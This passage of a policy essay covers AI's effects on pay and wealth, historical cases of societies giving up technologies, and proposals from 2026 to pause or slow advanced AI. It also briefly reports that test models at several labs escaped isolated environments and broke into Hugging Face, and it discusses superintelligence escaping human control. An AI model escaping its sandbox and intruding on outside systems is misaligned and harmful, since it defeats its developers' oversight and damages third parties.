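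To test whether the purchases reduced protest, the study used the weather, because people are more likely to demonstrate on a fine day and the weather has nothing to do with the police. Good weather brought out fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also gained. They went on to develop more software, for ordinary customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export.

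So unrest led to contracts, the contracts paid for better AI, and the AI made unrest less likely. The study can't show that the Chinese government would have been in danger without the cameras, since most local protests never threaten it. Governments also don't all use the technology in the same way. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and the European Union has outlawed most live use by police in public places. But those limits depend on courts and voters with the power to enforce them. Where courts and voters lack that power, the technology makes it harder for them to gain it. AI could similarly change the β in the wage example by weakening unions or elections. Comparisons between France and the United States miss this effect of technology on institutions, because computers didn't overturn either country's constitution.

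### AI and pay so far

AI has not yet had a clear effect on wage inequality. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as accountants, teachers and software developers, to official pay records. They report that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and they ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time, but very little of that saving led to higher pay.

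American data look worse for the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work, while older people in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Pay hardly changed. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among Americans in the most exposed jobs, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into them.

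The evidence doesn't establish that Danish institutions explain the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly measured what happened to people who already had jobs, while the American losses are among people trying to get one. German companies adjusted to robots by hiring fewer beginners, and the effect took years to show up in the totals.

American wage inequality has fallen sharply since the start of the pandemic, reversing about a third of its earlier rise, according to the World Inequality Lab. Employers were short of workers and had to raise pay in low-wage jobs. Chatbots spread during the same years, so any effect they had on wages was too small to outweigh an ordinary labour shortage.

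Company profits may be better evidence of AI's effect on inequality than wages. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina and colleagues, 2024) followed American companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that those that hired more AI specialists grew faster. Most of the extra growth went to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. By late 2025, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, nearly all of them involved in AI, made up about 40% of the index's value. These gains go to shareholders, so studies of wages would miss them.

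All of these studies describe AI that answered questions, made predictions or helped with parts of a job. Agents that do a day's work unsupervised are too new for the studies to cover them much, and they could affect pay quite differently.

### If wages mattered less

Between 1980 and 2017, the top 1%'s share of national income rose by 3 percentage points in Europe and 10 in America. If computers and world trade add 3 points in a rich country with European institutions, then American institutions added up to 7 of America's 10 points. The actual figure is lower, because some of those 7 points came from owning companies that supply the rest of the world. But if institutions added even half of the 7, the choice of laws mattered about as much to the people at the top as four decades of new technology did.

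O'Neill and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects AI to make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and blames capitalism rather than AI. But Denmark is also capitalist, and the poorer half of its population gets 23% of the income. Judging by the record since 1980, Danes would probably fare much better than Americans under advanced AI.

The trouble is how Denmark does it. Unions, labour laws and good schools make incomes more equal by making wages more equal. They can do little for people who have no wages. If everyone lived on what they own and earned the same rate of return, as in Trammell and Patel's calculation for the United States, shares of income before any pensions or benefits would match today's shares of wealth, which Gómez-Carrera and colleagues also report:

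| | Top 1%, income now | Top 1%, wealth | Poorer half, income now | Poorer half, wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.7% | 34.8% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 13.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| Denmark | 12.2% | 20.5% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| France | 11.8% | 27.4% | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| Italy | 9.1% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 2.5% |

The top 1% in Germany, France and Italy would take a larger share of income than the American top 1% takes today, and the Danish top 1% would take almost exactly the American share. The poorer half would get less than 5% in every country. The top 1%'s share would still vary between countries, but the institutions that now give the poorer half about a fifth of income would make almost no difference to its share.

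Governments could make up the difference. To keep the poorer half of France at its present 20% of income, the state would have to give them about another 15% of national income every year, as benefits or company shares. That is a large but not absurd amount, since the countries of Western and Northern Europe already collect about 47% of national income. But they raise much of that money from wages, and the new money would have to come from the owners of the machines, when nobody could threaten them with a strike.

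## When societies have given up a technology

If unions and labour laws could do little about inequality once machines did most of the work, it matters a great deal whether countries could decline to build the machines. Technological determinists say that nobody turns down a technology with large, quick advantages for long. The usual counterexample is Japan, which supposedly had some of the best guns in the world and gave them up for more than two centuries.

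### The samurai and the gun

The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In 1543, during a long civil war in Japan, Portuguese sailors arrived with two matchlock guns, and a local lord bought them. Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) repeats Perrin's figures of 10,000 gunners in a single army by 1575 and 40,000 in the invasion of Korea about twenty years later. Historians now think the first figure is probably too high, but nobody doubts that guns spread fast.

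In 1603 the Tokugawa family became shoguns, the military rulers of all Japan, and they stayed in power until the 1860s. According to Perrin, the samurai hated guns because a barely trained peasant could use one to kill a man who had practised with a sword since childhood. The government turned gun-making into a monopoly, ordered very few guns and let them fall out of use. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that it never formally banned them. Perrin concluded that people can control technology, and he hoped Japan could be a model for dealing with nuclear weapons. Watt doubted that the example of a closed feudal country in a long peace could support such broad conclusions.

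Dafoe accepts most of Perrin's story but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He told 80,000 Hours that the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan forgot how. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships, some of them steamers that could move against the wind, and demanded trade. He showed the Japanese what his cannons could do, gave them white flags to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when new leaders took power in the emperor's name and set out to copy Western industry and weapons. Dafoe's theory of military-economic competition implies that Japan was free to choose only until stronger countries took an interest. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan would have had much less time if it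 had not been an island.

### Guns in the villages

Japan did not give up guns, however. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the following year.

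The historian David Howell argues that villagers saw guns mainly as farm tools, for killing or scaring off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Estimates for the whole country range from 150,000 to 200,000 guns. Warriors also kept their guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes how guns became symbols of rank as well as tools, and Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, finds that they increasingly appeared outside battle, for example in parades. Samurai schools taught marksmanship as a martial art, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

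Dafoe is right that the shoguns paid gunsmiths a stipend whether they made guns or not. But gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, so production grew when it should have been dying out. It then fell to 500 a year at most by about 1700. Some lords also evaded the controls. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade at the shoguns' gun-making centre and then opened a gun works at home, according to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land and tourism.

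Japan did give up shooting people, and with it the effort to make better guns. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which replaced the matchlock in Europe. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks never caught on in Japan. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and peasants not to fire on each other. Peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. The shoguns backed this agreement with terror. In 1610 they threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages also decided who could keep a gun, and one took a gun from a man it considered selfish.

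This is still an impressive case of restraint, but in using and improving guns rather than in owning them. It also began after the shoguns had defeated every rival who might have wanted better guns. Restraint did not change who held power in Japan. The rules were meant mostly to separate warriors from commoners, so they reinforced a hierarchy that the civil war had already settled.

### After Perry

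Japan was weak in 1853 mainly because it had missed the industrial revolution, as had nearly every other country outside Europe and North America. Giving up guns had little to do with it. China had never stopped making guns and cannons, and Britain still defeated it in 1842, with the help of steamships. A few thousand more matchlocks a year would not have kept Perry away. Dafoe's point about competition still holds, but it applies more to steam power and heavy industry than to firearms.

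Because it had fallen behind, Japan lost control of its own tariffs under treaties it signed in the 1850s, and it did not fully recover that control until 1911. Falling behind also changed who ruled the country. Weapons poured in after 1853, but as Romanchev (2024) points out, the Japanese used them in the civil war that led to the Restoration instead of against foreigners. Most of the winning leaders were samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains whose lords had been on the losing side when the Tokugawa won control in 1600. Within ten years they had abolished the domains, introduced conscription and ended the samurai's stipends. Two and a half centuries of isolation had preserved Tokugawa rule, but the sudden arrival of foreign technology helped the family's old enemies replace it.

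Ordinary Japanese people did give up their guns in 1945 and 1946, under American occupation. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 898,000 swords. The police spread rumours that the occupiers had special detectors, and some people buried their weapons out of fear. Japan's strict modern gun laws come from this programme. It worked because a foreign army had complete control of a defeated country, and no one could use that method on the United States or China.

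### Germs and secrecy

Several countries developed biological weapons in the twentieth century. The United States ran a large programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that biological weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, so the United States had more to lose than to gain from developing them further.

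The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons, and nearly 190 have joined. But it has no inspectors, and negotiations to add some collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The Soviet Union helped to draw up the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

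The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, cheated for nearly twenty years. This did not make it noticeably more powerful, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads and could hardly threaten anyone with a weapon it denied having. Countries can survive a rival's cheating if the forbidden technology adds little to the rival's strength, but secret work on advanced AI might add a great deal. The convention mostly helped the countries that had nuclear weapons, by discouraging a cheaper alternative to them.

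### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, most of which abandoned it. This is the best evidence that governments can forgo a weapon that would give them an enormous advantage.

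Countries have given up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and became permanent in 1995. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member had to promise never to get any. In return, the five agreed to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five is close to giving up its last one. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country that has them has joined it.

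India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before its first nuclear test in 2006. Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, and they are right that the weapons have not been abolished. But more than 180 countries have no bomb, including rich ones such as Germany, Japan and South Korea that could certainly build one. Those three rely on American protection, which partly substitutes for having their own. Inspectors can also find enrichment plants and reactors, and other countries can bomb these sites, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025.

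South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six around 1990, when the Cuban troops it feared were leaving Angola and the white government was preparing to share power. Some historians suspect that the government also didn't want to leave the bombs to its successors. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996, in exchange for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have deterred Russia, but other governments have still taken its experience as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons.

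Of all these cases, restraint had the greatest effect on who held power under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made a temporary lead permanent. The five countries that the treaty favours are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. An AI treaty that let the present leaders keep what they had built and stopped everyone else from catching up would have a similar effect, and other countries would have good reason to refuse it.

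### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned human cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a non-binding declaration. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human exists. Trying to clone one would still be dangerous. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2017 put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies.

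Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because there were much safer ways to protect the children from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited inherited gene editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Some American start-ups have since raised money to work on it.

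The taboo has mostly held, although one scientist with a small team broke it. He gained nothing that could force others to follow. Parents who want to avoid a hereditary disease can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one, and an edited child takes twenty years to grow up, so Barnett and colleagues' objection to cloning as a test case applies here too. Restraint hasn't changed who holds power so far, but the twins are only eight, and it might one day if editing could make the children of the rich healthier or cleverer than everyone else's.

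### Forgetting how to make a bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that, contrary to a common view, the atom bomb could be uninvented. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that much of what designers know is tacit, meaning that they learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. For example, a designer learns to judge whether a small change to a tested design will matter by working with experienced colleagues. If countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the last people with this judgment would retire, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb even if it had blueprints and physics textbooks.

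The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that a written design is not enough to build one quickly. The United States took about three years. The Soviet Union took about four after 1945, even though spies had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five after 1947, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. If written information had been the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been much quicker.

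The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material it needed to refurbish old warheads. It had kept few records, and most of the experts had left. When engineers got the process working again in the 2000s, the new material was not good enough. They discovered that an impurity in the original had mattered, which its makers hadn't known.

Reinventing nuclear weapons would still be easier than inventing them was, because everyone would know that a bomb was possible. A crude design also needs less skill than a modern warhead. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a loss of skill could make a return to nuclear weapons slower and more visible, which would give other countries time to react. They did not claim it would make a return impossible.

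The argument applies only partly to AI, because a trained model is a file. Suppose 8% of a country's bomb designers retire every year and nobody replaces them. After 30 years only 8% are left, probably too few to make a team. Now suppose 1,000 people have a copy of a banned model and each copy has a 10% chance of disappearing in any year. After 30 years about 42 copies remain, and one is enough to make a thousand more. Whoever finds a copy doesn't need to understand how the model was trained.

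Training a more capable model takes tacit skill, and making the chips takes far more. Very few companies can produce the most advanced ones, and their engineers learn much of the work on the factory floor. If those factories closed for a generation, people might forget how to run them, and the old chips would gradually fail. But advanced chips have many other uses, so a ban aimed only at superintelligence would probably leave the factories open. Unlike a retired bomb, a saved model might also be able to teach newcomers some of what its makers knew.

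### When restraint holds

Maas and the AI researcher Katja Grace have each collected cases of restraint to show that it is more common than people think. Grace's examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) include nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Another is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She finds human genetic engineering notable because many countries have avoided it without a treaty that binds them all, although it might have made them more competitive.

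Maas lists atomic aircraft, weather weapons and an early Soviet version of the internet among the technologies societies have given up. Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. For centuries, people in England avoided building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

These lists are useful, but many of the technologies on them were not very tempting. The United States cancelled its atomic aircraft in 1961 after about 15 years of work, by which time missiles could already do the same job. A bomb of Teller's size would have had few targets. Maas also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, but there was no such ban. He says electric cars lost out in early twentieth-century America partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy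 batteries and a short range.

Societies seem to have found it easier to give up a technology when it offered only a weak advantage, had a substitute, was produced in ways outsiders could see, had few suppliers, or provoked moral revulsion. The main cases met different ones of these conditions.

| | Advantage given up | Substitute | Visible production | Possible makers | Revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
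| Better guns in Japan | Small in peacetime | Existing guns, swords | Mostly | A few towns | Little |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | No | Many countries | Strong |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | A nuclear ally | Usually | Few at first | Strong against use |
| Cloned or edited babies | Slow to appear | Embryo testing | No | Many laboratories | Strong |

Of these technologies, only nuclear weapons offered a large and immediate advantage, and restraint stopped most newcomers but not the countries that were already ahead. It worked largely because production was visible and suppliers were few, which allowed a handful of governments to police the rest. Revulsion is less reliable. It helped send He Jiankui to prison but had no apparent effect on Biopreparat, whose staff worked in secret with their government's approval.

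Maas adds that restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to build, brings in no profit along the way and belongs to a single institution. A government can cancel such a project quickly, and few people outside the project will complain. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

Grace makes a more promising argument about the size of the advantage. Countries race for a weapon because they expect to control it. If their leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape human control, building it first would no longer look like winning, and each country could have a selfish reason to stop, whatever the others did. The temptation to build it would go from very strong to weak without any change in the technology. The argument depends on leaders agreeing about the danger, though, and even one government that felt confident of keeping control would still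 have a strong reason to build it.

### The technologies nobody remembers

The historical record may make restraint look rarer than it is, because a rejected technology may leave only a memo in an archive, or nothing, instead of the factories, patents and ruins that an adopted one leaves. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses enormous wooden towers that stood near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down, and few people have heard of them. If structures that large can be forgotten, so can rejected plans. Maas also thinks historians are too quick to assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked.

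There is also a bias toward overcounting the cases in which societies gave up a technology. Officials often describe cancelling a useless weapon as restraint, and a technology that people have avoided for thirty years may only be delayed.

Counting forgotten rejections also does less than it might seem to make restraint look likely for AI. Suppose people considered 120 technologies, adopted 90 and rejected 30, but only 10 of the rejections left a record. A historian would count 10 rejections in 100 known cases, a rate of 10%, when the true rate is 25%. Now suppose 45 of the adopted technologies offered a large, quick advantage, but only 3 of the rejected ones did. Among these 48, which resemble advanced AI in that respect, the true rate of rejection is about 6%. The forgotten cases would make restraint look more likely for AI only if many of them had offered an advantage that large, but such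 technologies are the most likely to have attracted rivals, spies and investors, who tend to leave records.

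## Could the world give up advanced AI now?

Like nuclear weapons, advanced AI depends on equipment that few suppliers can make. By the end of 2026, researchers had worked out in some detail how governments could use this dependence to halt AI development, but the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, have so far rejected much milder ideas.

### The bills in Congress and Parliament

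In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office cited these incidents as a reason for the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

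The act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. An American law can't stop a laboratory in Shanghai, so the act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

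How much the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best models of late 2026 arguably already meet the first half of that definition. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A ban using the first definition would come close to giving up advanced AI altogether, while the second would still let companies build AI that does most jobs about as well as a person.

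The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the same month, defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. A system that replaced half the country's office workers and obeyed the government would be legal. The bill would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources used to build such AI.

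Neither bill is likely to pass. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the American bill as unlikely to get through a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's help.

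### Slowing down instead of stopping

Dario Amodei has a different proposal, which he calls pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting the training of new models. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

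On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are very large, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first is a strong reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that China also kept and that both sides could check. The second shows that a pause would mean losing or delaying large benefits. His case therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that people can build advanced AI safely, and Amodei runs a company whose business depends on that claim being true.

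His main measure for slowing AI is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but a measure would have to slow AI many times more than this to have much effect on who holds power in 2100.

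Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as possible.

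### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since taken two small steps toward Amodei's position, neither of which limits what anyone may build. Amodei points out that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps like his embedded evaluators, and that it has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

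China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while President Xi Jinping has spoken of AI that will "always remain under human control" (both quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill*, 2026). The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to protect an American monopoly. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports even as it seeks China's cooperation on safety. China would therefore be agreeing to slow down while it was behind.

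The American government is tightening those controls. On 16 November it restricted China's remote use of advanced American chips, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Many Chinese companies had been renting computing power in South-East Asia because they could not buy the chips. The rules will probably slow Chinese AI for a while, but they are designed to win the AI race, and they make an agreement to end that race harder to reach.

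### Why neither wants to stop first

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two countries each decide whether to build advanced AI or abstain, and an invented score measures how well each does. The table gives one country's scores, and the same scores apply to its rival.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |

If its rival abstains, a country gets a payoff of 4 by building advanced AI and 3 by abstaining. If its rival builds, the country gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. Building is better either way, so both countries build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both abstaining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

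Companies describe their situation in much the same way. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

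Now suppose that building alone is worth only 2, because the AI might escape its builder's control. If the rival abstains, abstaining gets 3 and building gets 2, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement that both are keeping. This is the argument Katja Grace made about fear of losing control. But if the rival builds, building still gets 1 and abstaining gets 0, so a race is stable too. Which of these happens depends on trust. If q is the chance that the rival abstains, then abstaining is better when

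3q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which means when q is above one half. Two governments could both be frightened of superintelligence and still race toward it because each thought the other probably would.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. That position fits the second game, since in the first he would want to keep building even after everyone else had stopped. Which game leaders think they are in depends on whether they think AI is safe to build. Those who think it is safe will see the first game and expect others to cheat on a pause. The dispute between Amodei and Lifland about whether a pause is possible is therefore partly about whether AI is safe.

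Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even in the first game. If a country that cheats has a chance d of getting caught, and scores 0 when it is, its expected score from cheating is 4 × (1 − d). That is less than the 3 it would get from restraint once d exceeds one in four, which is not a demanding standard. But the payoff from cheating could be much higher than 4. If superintelligence would give a lone builder a lead that nobody could close, the prize might be worth 30, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 90%. Inspectors would also have to find the project early enough for other countries to stop it, or getting caught would not reduce the cheater's score to 0.

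AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a way to get such high odds. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with physical access and permission to read messages, code and computing records. This would probably catch cheating in companies both sides know about, but it would do less to catch a secret military laboratory.

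Some economists are more hopeful because countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each country gets 3 a year while both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 4 for one year, after which the agreement collapses and both get 1 a year. A country then doesn't gain by cheating as long as it values next year at least a third as much as this one, and most governments are that patient. But this holds only if cheating brings no lasting advantage. A country that used its year to build superintelligence might get 4 every year from then on, and the more it valued those future years, the more tempted it would be to cheat.

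The 0 for stopping alone may be too low, at least for the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from American models, for instance by training on their output. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is a good argument that the United States could slow down alone for some months without losing its lead, but a much weaker argument for stopping alone, because other countries would eventually overtake it.

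### Chips that can run AI but not train it

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would lack some of the operations that training needs but would run existing models quickly. Some could have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this could stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years.

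People could keep using the AI they already had, so businesses would lose much less than in a shutdown. Companies would also have a new reason to buy chips with a model built in, because the model would no longer go out of date within months.

The proposal relies on very few companies being able to make AI chips. The figures below come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the industry's supply chain.

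| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits | One Dutch company, ASML |
| Making the most advanced processors | About 92% in Taiwan |
| Joining processors and memory into one package | About 90% one company, TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies |
| Finished AI chips | About 86% one company |

The printing machines are also hard to smuggle. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen, with Fithian and Holliday, writes that each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes and its mirrors come from a single German company. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could halt production entirely if they had to, and that nobody could now build a secret factory that could make leading AI chips.

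Existing chips would need monitoring until they wore out or their owners replaced them. Fithian thinks this is manageable because only cheating on a huge scale would be worthwhile. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A cheater would have to run a similar number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

The plan needs both the United States and China. Fithian says other countries could greatly slow a superpower that insisted on building advanced AI, but that forcing one to stop would be much harder than getting it to agree. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he says this could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled something important.

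### A draft treaty

The most detailed legal plan is a year older. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, run its council and press other countries to join.

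The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is stricter than a freeze, because even retraining some existing models would be illegal. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so people could keep using it but could not retrain it.

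To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep elsewhere more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country was building superintelligence anyway, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

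The treaty would also ban some research, a step Scher and colleagues dislike but consider unavoidable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

### Better algorithms, hidden chips and existing models

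The ban on research matters because training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes N₀ chips today and the need falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

N₀ / gᵗ

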